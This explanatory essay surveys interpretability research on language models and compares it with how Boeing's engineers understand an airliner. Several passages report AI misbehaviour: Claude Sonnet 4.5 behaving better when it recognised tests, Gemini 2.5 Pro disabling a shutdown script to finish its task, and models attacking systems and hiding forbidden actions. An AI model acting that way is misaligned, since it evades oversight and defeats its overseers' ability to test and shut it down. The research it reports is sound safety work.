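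A circuit includes connections as well as neurons, so even one with two hundred neurons can be hard to follow. Starting from the thousand most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the preference. Their tracing also holds attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why attention moves information from one word to another.

For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Altering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, mostly in the expected way. On most of 50 such questions, altering one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.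 The two studies found very similar steps in different models using different tools, which is better evidence for those steps than either study alone.

Arora and colleagues also found neurons for addition. For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron affected the answer mainly when the sum ended in that digit. The neurons for the tens digit were less precise and may track the approximate size of the sum, as Haiku's rough path does. However, the neurons' automatically written descriptions rarely mentioned arithmetic. One neuron for sums ending in 7 had a description about years in texts on American presidents, which was true but left out the neuron's role in addition.

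Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on computer code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, so it is harder for training to spread one idea over many neurons.

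The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model then produces a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

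Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or, if it lies inside another list, two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, so the model writes one closing bracket. Two in ten give 0.2, so it writes two. But two in forty give only 0.05, so the model should write one closing bracket when two are needed. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Stray opening brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake, two closing brackets where one was needed.

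This is much closer to a full explanation than the graph of the rabbit couplet, because it covers a whole task and predicts where the model will go wrong. But interpreting each of the three circuits by hand took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues had chosen those three because they looked simple.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. To match an ordinary model's ability, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run. Making a model larger improves the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with translations between the two sets of activations. In one experiment, they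 changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead splits an ordinary model's weights into sparse pieces, which avoids training a new model.

Small circuits can mislead too. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which replicates the main results, reports evidence that the circuits do not match what the models compute. Gao and colleagues had warned that holding the rest of a model at its average is an imperfect test. The evidence for the bracket circuit goes beyond that test, since the circuit predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for.

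Most of a sparse model is also still unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write short descriptions of when a single weight matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. About 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a description that held up, compared with 0.4% in a small ordinary model. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse model and an ordinary model of the same design, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. The descriptions don't cover what a weight contributes.

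### From one answer to an ability

A person who has studied one of Haiku's graphs can explain a particular answer and support the explanation with experiments, but it is uncertain how far the explanation extends to other answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they considered common to the three languages, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Someone comparing the graphs would therefore underestimate how much the answers have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active in all of them.

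Addition is the main exception, because Ameisen and colleagues could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most connections between the features active on these sums made sense. Across all kinds of text, connections are much harder to interpret, because two features can be strongly connected but never active together. Even with addition, the researchers made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone. For example, they thought the feature for 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5.

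The five tests give mixed results. A reader can follow the simplified diagram of 36 + 59 in a minute, though not the arithmetic underneath. She can predict that replacing Texas with California will change the capital the model names, but she would have guessed 92 where the model answered 91. She could write down the nine connections that close a quotation, but could not build Haiku's adding mechanism from its diagram. If she looks up a feature, she finds some examples and a label that may be wrong. She also can't learn from the diagram how often Haiku adds correctly or which sums it gets wrong. Working that out from separate graphs for all 10,000 sums, at an hour each, would take her about five working years.

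## Reading a language model neuron by neuron

Each answer needs its own attribution graph, but the model's neurons stay the same. If each neuron had one job that a person could name, researchers could write a dictionary of neurons once and consult it for any answer. For years, most researchers considered this hopeless. But in late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, reported that most neurons are readable.

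### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A notorious neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated functions. Language models looked even harder to interpret in two 2023 studies that Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In one, of a small single-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the other, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

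The usual explanation was superposition, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 can't be interpreted by itself because it fires for both "cat" and "chair". With three neurons, using pairs represents no more concepts than using one neuron per concept, but ten neurons have 45 pairs and a thousand have 499,500.

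If a text mentions a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, so their activity doesn't show whether the text also mentions bread. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. This is a reasonable assumption for language, since any one sentence mentions very few of the things a model has learned about.

The pairing is arbitrary, which is a problem for anyone who wants to read neurons. The network could just as well have used neurons 1 and 2 for bread. Knowing which things share a neuron would tell a reader almost nothing, and she would have to undo the overlap before studying anything else.

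Researchers built sparse autoencoders to do this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list of features, then rebuilds the activations from that list. It is trained to rebuild them accurately, with a penalty for using many features at once. Suppose the three neurons have activations of 1, 1 and 0. The autoencoder could rebuild these with two features, one for each active neuron, or with a single "cat" feature. The penalty is smaller for the single feature, so training favours it. The substitute that Ameisen and colleagues used for their graphs is closely related to a sparse autoencoder.

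The method found many features that people could name, but the rebuilt activations were never exact. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with those rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time usually makes its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. To trace a circuit, researchers need autoencoders at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse.

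### The neurons, read again

Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition, but in October 2026, by then at Goodfire, argued that the field had misinterpreted it. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Another standard example was a circuit in which InceptionV1 seemed to store "car" in an arbitrary combination of neurons for dogs, so that later neurons could read it out. But no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit like it.

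Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were readable. Cammarata blames weak tools and the network's design. Engineers have since improved the design of such networks to help deep layers learn. In a network with those improvements but the same size and training pictures, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for cars in general, and a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition, the idea that networks represent unrelated things with the same neurons when they have too few, predicts instead that the small versions would be the least readable. This makes the result the best evidence in the essay, though it comes from image networks.

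Some neurons still look like mixtures because, during training, they expand from detecting one thing to detecting related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily conclude that the things it detects are unrelated.

The essay's most quoted figures concern Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth version of the cut-off, and multiplies the results. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats these as two poles that may have different jobs. In preliminary checks, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

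These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to steam engines and to sea voyages in general. Cammarata considers the overall score a rough guide and kept it in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports firmer tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts used to zero, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations.

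They then examined what a neuron does when it is strongly active, tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped the cases in which similar connections mattered. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare role connected with tornadoes. But some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

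Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since even a description as loose as "places in America" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text.

Simulation, in which the second model guesses from the description how active a neuron would be at each token, is harder. When the researchers switched a neuron off and put in the model's guesses for strong activations, they repaired 73% of the damage that such guesses could possibly repair. The second model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of existing text, which would be hard to do with a wrong description.

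*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what comes out of a neuron. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the token's own list. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would see two unrelated functions.

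Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same in most layers, so one dictionary could work for nearly the whole model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

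The studies count different things. Cammarata has to judge whether the hackers' tool and the evangelist are one job or two, while Shone and Dunlap count a single contribution. Their 1% figure also applies to one moment at a time. A neuron that contributes one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would pass their test, and Cammarata would count it as two clean poles, but a reader would still need two entries for it in the dictionary.

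### What the critics replied

A description can be no better than the texts it is based on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, and proposes tests on nonsense, on malicious prompts and on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. People want to understand models partly to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation should tell someone more about the model's behaviour than they could learn by reading the prompt.

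inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models. In every ordinary family of models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. But because the total number of neurons grew faster, the number needed for each token rose. The Goodfire result also looks a little less tidy on closer inspection, because one group of neurons in that model is always in use and Tigges and colleagues had left it alone. Counting that group, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 8%.

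inneratom-ai suspects that mixture-of-experts models make neurons look neater than they are. The model sends similar tokens to the same expert, so an expert's neurons meet a narrow range of text. In two such models, a standard method for grouping similar tokens made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. Goodfire's model sorts its tokens differently, and nobody has yet done this check on it.

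The more serious objection is that readable neurons may still not explain complex behaviour. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Someone could accept both Hilton's figure and Cammarata's, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how a model writes a program or wins an argument. ARC's clear descriptions of five units in its small network did not explain the network's accuracy, and the description of Llama's neuron for sums ending in 7 left out the neuron's role in adding numbers.

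A dictionary of neurons can still be useful without an account of how the neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by their descriptions and by what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model.

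### One minute per neuron

Suppose, optimistically, that every neuron in Qwen3-32B has a good one-line description. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or 1,638,400 in total. A person who spent one minute on each neuron would need about 27,300 hours, or nearly 14 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Reading each neuron's two poles separately would double the time. By Cammarata's estimate, about 65,000 to 130,000 of the poles would not yet have a description.

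At the end she would know what the neurons respond to, assuming she remembered them all, but not how they interact. A neuron can directly affect any neuron in a later layer, which makes about 1.3 trillion pairs. At a minute each, studying them would take her eleven million working years. Most of these connections hardly matter, and if only the ten strongest into each neuron did, she could read them in 137 years. That would still leave out attention and the way neurons work in combination, as those for "Texas" and "capital" do.

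She might prefer to explain a single token. The figures from inneratom-ai show how many neurons that involves, if the model is to predict almost as well as usual:

| Family | Neurons per token, smallest model | Neurons per token, largest model | Reading time for the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 14,000 | 286,000 | 2.4 working years |
| Qwen3 | 31,000 | 187,000 | 1.6 working years |
| Granite | 121,000 | 170,000 | 1.4 working years |
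| OLMo | 45,000 | 105,000 | 0.9 working years |

The largest model in the Qwen3 row has 14 billion parameters, less than half as many as Qwen3-32B. The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced were far smaller, with a few hundred neurons, because they explained only why a model preferred one answer to another. They did not need to include the neurons that kept the sentence grammatical and on topic. Much of the progress in explaining language models comes from asking narrower questions in this way.

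### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott had argued a year earlier, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), that the aim itself creates the difficulty, because researchers want a detailed description of a huge model that is also short enough for a person to hold in mind. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a paragraph is less than a kilobyte, a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far simpler model.

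A rougher summary is always possible, but it will leave out the exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right. Dangerous failures tend to happen in those cases, so a summary that covers only the ordinary ones is of little use for safety. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar argument about Go, though the worst result of overlooking an exception there is a lost game.

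Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying AI models the way other sciences study complex systems. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many of a model's neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make the model more honest. They suspect that single components are the wrong place to look, because models often behave much as before when someone removes whole layers.

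They also point to the field's record. One popular method highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision, but its output hardly changed when researchers replaced whole layers of the network with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but it responded to something else when researchers used a different collection of sentences. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a team needed months to find a group of components for one task, and these did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

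The argument about length is convincing against the hope for one short explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker against a dictionary or a set of diagrams. An encyclopaedia is also too long for a paragraph, and people learn from it by looking up the articles they need. This works if the articles make sense separately. For a model, that depends on how nearly decomposable it is, which we can't tell from the size of the file.

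The argument about exceptions also counts against higher-level descriptions, perhaps more heavily, because a single pattern for honesty is much shorter than any circuit and must leave out more. Studying a mechanism can even reveal exceptions, as it did with Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit. The comparison with the weather is not very encouraging for anyone who wants a short account, because forecasters rely on enormous calculations that none of them could follow by hand.

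Some purposes, such as showing that a model has no way to deceive, seem to need a nearly complete explanation of the model. Someone searching for a pattern for dishonesty has to know what to look for, and if they find none, the model may still have another way to deceive. Only an account of everything the model computes could support a claim that something is absent. The prospect of supporting such claims was a large part of reverse-engineering's original appeal, and higher-level methods offer no other way to do it.

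Cammarata would blame much of this record on poor tools and older network designs. The BERT neuron may have made the same contribution in two kinds of text, as the "John" neuron did, though nobody can tell from the texts alone. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote before the neuron studies appeared, but those studies mostly concern single parts, and the objection was always about putting the parts together.

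### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Some of the people best placed to attempt a complete explanation have decided to work on other things. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network and its clock, runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. At the end of 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering in favour of problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer.

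Progress had disappointed researchers. Sparse autoencoders still made sizeable errors, with no sign that these would go away. Models had also started to work in long conversations and use other software, so an explanation of one run through the network covered less and less of what they did. Self-repair made experiments harder to interpret, because when someone switches off one part of a model, later parts may compensate and make the missing part look less important than it was. Networks designed to be readable remained too expensive to replace the leading models.

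Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reduce their errors. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admits to having learned little in the first half of 2024. The team learned more when it applied the method to specific tasks. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had expected, but when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple weighted sums of the activations worked better.

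Work by another laboratory, Anthropic, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 impressed them. In Anthropic's usual safety tests, the model's rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations for a prompt about being tested with those for a prompt about a real conversation, and subtracted the difference from the model's activations while it ran. The rate of bad behaviour then rose to about 8%. The researchers could do this with very little idea of how the model recognised a test.

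Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside a model. The discussion page for *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction came first. Once they made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They had found a cause they could change, but they still didn't know how the model's layers handle two conflicting instructions.

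One commenter on that page objects that people who plan for a particular use rarely make great discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, least of all within ten years. The team replies that this may well be true and that some researchers should keep working without a particular use in mind, but it expects that too many already do because they enjoy it. The team considers complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't rule out that it will succeed.

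Anthropic had been more hopeful in April 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, according to AI Frontiers. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team that had traced the rabbit couplet was turning to work that could help with safety, mostly within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and this behavior needed explaining. Newer models also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more.

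These decisions show how much work two well-equipped teams think a complete explanation would take, and how soon they expect to need results. They are weaker evidence that no such explanation exists. Still, Anthropic made its announcement ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their case for readable neurons, and readable neurons had not made a complete explanation easy to produce.

### Explanations that an AI writes

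No person has 14 years to spend on a dictionary, but AI agents can write and read one, and Goodfire already uses them for both. Whether this helps the person depends on what the agents finally tell her.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for turning a model's activations directly into sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model. The first receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a description of them. The second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations closely match the originals. If the activations encode that the user is probably a nurse, for instance, a description that omits this makes the activations harder to rebuild.

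The descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and confirmed these cases with other methods. In exercises where agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with such descriptions did better than those without them.

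However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which a sentence about a calm harbour stands for an error in arithmetic. Both begin as ordinary language models, though, so their words at least start out with the usual meanings. A more likely problem is that a description is mostly right but contains a few invented details. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words, and that the copy writing the description may invent the thoughts a monitor is supposed to catch. Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on such descriptions, but Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

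Even a true description of the activations covers only what they contain at one point. While Haiku adds 36 and 59, the description might read "the sum is about 92 and ends in 5". That would be a real discovery about the model, but it would leave out how the two pieces of information arose and how they combine into 95. The description might also read "carry the 1", which would be as false as Haiku's own account.

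A person can in principle learn a mechanism from an explanation, whether a human or an AI wrote it. If an AI agent had found the clock procedure in the weights of the addition network and sent Nanda a page about it, that page would have contained the mechanism, and anyone could have checked it with a pencil and a few ablations. An explanation of the bracket circuit would also fit on a page.

The trouble starts when the mechanism is too long to write out on a page. Suppose an agent has studied 200,000 neurons and reports that the model refused a request because it estimated that the user was a child. The reader of this report, like a patient told that her thyroid is underactive, has learned something true and can act on it. She can predict that the model will probably answer if the user is forty. But she doesn't know how the model estimates age or why this estimate outweighed everything else,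 and she has to trust the agent that it did.

She would be better off if she could question any sentence of the report and see the step beneath it, down to neurons that she can switch off to see what happens. Neuron descriptions allow this to some extent, because each one is about a particular neuron and she can use it to predict what that neuron does, but activations translated into words don't allow it as long as nobody can trace the words to their source. Either way, she will get through only a tiny part of the whole, so she must also trust that the agent chose the right neurons to mention.

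By the five tests, the dictionary has greatly improved only a person's ability to read a neuron picked at random. In 2023 she would usually have found nothing to read, but now she can expect a short description that predicts when the neuron is strongly active. If she strengthens the "John" neuron, she can predict that the name will become more likely in texts about both hackers and evangelists, but not whether it will become the most likely next token. She still couldn't follow the arithmetic for one token of Qwen3-32B, which would take about a thousand years at one multiplication a second.

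She also could not rebuild the model from its dictionary or work out how well the model performs. Guesses based on a description repaired 73% of the repairable damage for one neuron. If every neuron in 64 layers ran on such guesses, the errors would feed into one another, as errors did when ARC rounded a few weights in a network with 16 units.

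## An airliner, understood by an organisation

One person would need about 14 years to read a line about every neuron in Qwen3-32B. A common reply is that nobody understands a whole airliner either, yet airliners fly safely. Glende (1997), the 777's chief engineer for systems, writes in *The Boeing 777* that growing complexity and specialisation result in "no single person understanding all aspects of the development task". If the comparison holds, a network could be too large for any one person to understand, and a team could still understand it well, with each member knowing a part.

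### Three million parts, mostly fasteners

According to Petroski's *Invention by Design*, a 777 has over 3 million parts, but only about 130,000 different ones. Most of the rest are copies of the same rivets and bolts. In Global Fastener News' *Boeing* (2011), the manager who buys Boeing's fasteners says each 777 has 2.7 million of them. Alcoa, which makes some of them, has put the number at nearly one million. The figures may differ because a bolt with its nut and washer can count as one fastener or three.

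An engineer who understands one rivet understands every other rivet of that type, so the total number of parts is a poor measure of how hard the airplane is to explain. A person who spent a minute on each different part could get through all 130,000 in just over a working year. There is no such shortcut for the neurons of a language model, because training gives each one its own weights.

One count can fall while another rises. The newer 787 has only 1.8 million fasteners, partly because a single piece of carbon fibre in its fuselage replaces 1,500 aluminium sheets and 50,000 fasteners. But it has more than 8 million lines of software, which Aviation Today (2008) estimates is about four times as many as the 777.

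Suppliers wrote about 2.5 million new lines of software for the 777. Optional and ready-made programs bring the total to more than 4 million lines across 79 systems, according to Pehrson's *Software Development for the Boeing 777*. Gillette (1996), in *Managing megaprojects*, puts the work at 9 million hours, or 4,500 working years. Counts of the airplane's suppliers vary. Glende mentions 200 during development, Boeing (2011) more than 500, and the caption to a Boeing photograph, *777 Wing Assembly at Everett Facility*, more than 900 in 17 countries. These counts come from different years and may not include the same kinds of supplier.

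### Writing down what each part must do

Airliner manufacturers generally follow an industry guideline, ARP4754A, that tells them how to divide up the work. They start with what the whole airplane must do, assign each function to one or more systems, and divide the systems into items, such as a computer or a program. Every item has written requirements, and every requirement leads to a test or some other check. Here is a simplified example:

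```
airplane   the pilot can raise and lower the nose
system     the flight controls move the elevators on command
item       each flight computer uses the middle one of three commands
test       make one computer send a wrong command;
           the elevators must not follow it
```

Someone who finds a fault in the item can trace it up to the function it threatens, and someone who doubts that the pilot can always raise the nose can trace that function down to the test results.

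The 777 is older than this guideline, but Boeing organised its development in much the same way. Each system had a specification, from about 100 pages for the simplest to over 10,000 for the most complex. Boeing also kept a database of everything one system sent to another, with more than 40,000 digital items and 3,000 analogue signals. A program compared what each system sent with what the receiving system was designed to accept. For instance, if one system sent an altitude in feet and another needed it in metres, the program could report the mismatch even if no engineer understood both systems. The first two months of checking found over 50,000 discrepancies, and two months later 3,000 remained.

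Engineers write down the interfaces between an airliner's parts to make it nearly decomposable, but the parts can still affect one another in ways that nobody wrote down. Boeing therefore built a laboratory in which pilots could "fly" the 777's real wiring and electronics on the ground while computers simulated the air around them. *Testing Boeing's 777* (Lapin, 1995) reports that engineers found and corrected more than 650 problems there in three months of early testing. The process was less orderly than company accounts suggest. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), the final version of the key flight-control software came 11 months late, four weeks before Boeing delivered the first airplane, and some experts doubted that the company had left enough time to test it. Pehrson, who managed software engineering at Boeing, emphasises that the airplane reached its customer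 on schedule.

### From the pilot's hand to the elevator

The elevators are hinged surfaces at the tail that raise or lower the nose. On older airliners, cables connect them to the pilot's control column. The 777 uses electrical signals instead. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, describes what happens when a pilot pulls the column back:

1. Sensors turn the column's position into electrical signals.
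2. Four electronic units turn these signals into numbers and send them over three shared data lines to three flight computers.
3. Each computer works out how far the elevators should move. At low speed, a given pull makes the nose rise at a given rate. At high speed, it produces a given acceleration, which passengers feel as extra weight.
4. Each computer compares its result with those of the other two and uses the middle one.
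5. The electronic units turn the result into signals for hydraulic actuators, two on each elevator, which tilt the surface up. The air then pushes the tail down and the nose rises.

The fourth step protects against a faulty computer. Suppose two computers calculate 4.0 and 4.1 degrees, and a fault makes the third calculate 9. The middle value is 4.1, so the fault makes no difference, whereas the average would be 5.7. If all three computers fail, the electronic units bypass them and position the elevators directly from the column. If the electronics also fail, the crew still has mechanical control of the stabiliser (the small wing that the elevators are attached to) and of two panels on the main wings.

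An engineer can also look up details that seem puzzling, such as why the two actuators on one elevator often receive slightly different commands. No two actuators are exactly alike, so with identical commands each would try to hold the elevator in a slightly different position, and together they would twist it. Sensors measure the pressure in each actuator, and the computers adjust the two commands until the pressures match. The engineer can follow this without knowing anything about the rest of the airplane, and can check it by reading the two pressures.

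Boeing could test the rules for moving the control surfaces before it had built a 777. In 1992 its engineers installed them in a modified 757, and pilots flew it. When the 777 flew two years later, it handled almost exactly as the pilots expected from flying the 757.

Even good descriptions can conflict. Each flight computer contains three calculating sections, so it can keep working if one fails. Bartley calls the sections identical, while Flight International reports that they use different microprocessors. The difference matters because a design flaw in one type of processor could disable three identical sections at once. A reader can settle the conflict by looking up the processors. The reader can also read each computer's program, which has around 132,000 lines of code according to IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (1995).

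### Can a group understand what no member does?

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, discusses a physics paper with 99 authors that reported how long certain particles last before they decay. Many of the authors could not have said how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper, and none could have done the experiment alone. Hardwig sees two ways to describe such a case. Either a person can know something without having the evidence, by having good reasons to trust the people who do, or the group knows something that no member knows. Anyone who rejects both has to say that the experiment produced no knowledge, which is hard to believe.

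The same reasoning seems to apply to the 777. The engineer who designs an actuator can rely on somebody else to get the electrical supply right.

Understanding may be different, though. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a father who tells his child that faulty wiring burned down their house. If the father is reliable, the child now knows why the house burned down. But a child who has no idea how wiring could start a fire doesn't understand why. The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, such as explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Nobody can acquire an ability by trusting someone who has it.

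This objection is convincing about individuals but less so about groups. All five tests measure what a person can do, so an engineer doesn't pass them by trusting her colleagues. But Boeing's employees and suppliers can jointly explain the elevators, predict what a failure will do and build another airplane. By November 2011 they had started on the thousandth 777. If understanding is a set of abilities, it's hard to see why a group that has them should not count as understanding the airplane, though this doesn't help someone who hoped to understand it herself.

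### Overrating one's own grasp

People who depend on others' knowledge may not notice how little they know themselves. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets, helicopters and front-door locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated themselves again. They gave a third rating after answering a question that required real understanding, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards.

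Their ratings fell as they went along. After reading an expert's explanation, the students still gave their original understanding a low rating, though they felt they now understood the device better. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell much less for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits. People seem to be better at judging whether they can tell a story than whether they can explain a mechanism.

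The illusion was strongest for devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out from a device in front of them for what they already know. Other people's knowledge can have a similar effect. In experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016), people who read about an invented natural phenomenon claimed to understand it slightly better if they also read that scientists had explained it, but not if the scientists were keeping the explanation secret.

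An engineer with 10,000 pages of specifications within reach is at risk of both mistakes. None of these experiments tested engineers on their own airplanes, and specialists may well judge themselves more accurately. But the results are a good reason to ask people for an explanation instead of asking whether they have one.

### Software that the right people did not know about

Boeing's 737 MAX is a recent version of an airliner first approved in 1967. Its engines differ from those of earlier versions in size and position, and as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains, Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent. (The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, approves new airliners in the United States.) When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose.

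The first two safety issues the FAA (2021) lists are that MCAS relied on a single sensor and could reset and repeat its command. If the sensor was wrong, the software could therefore push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

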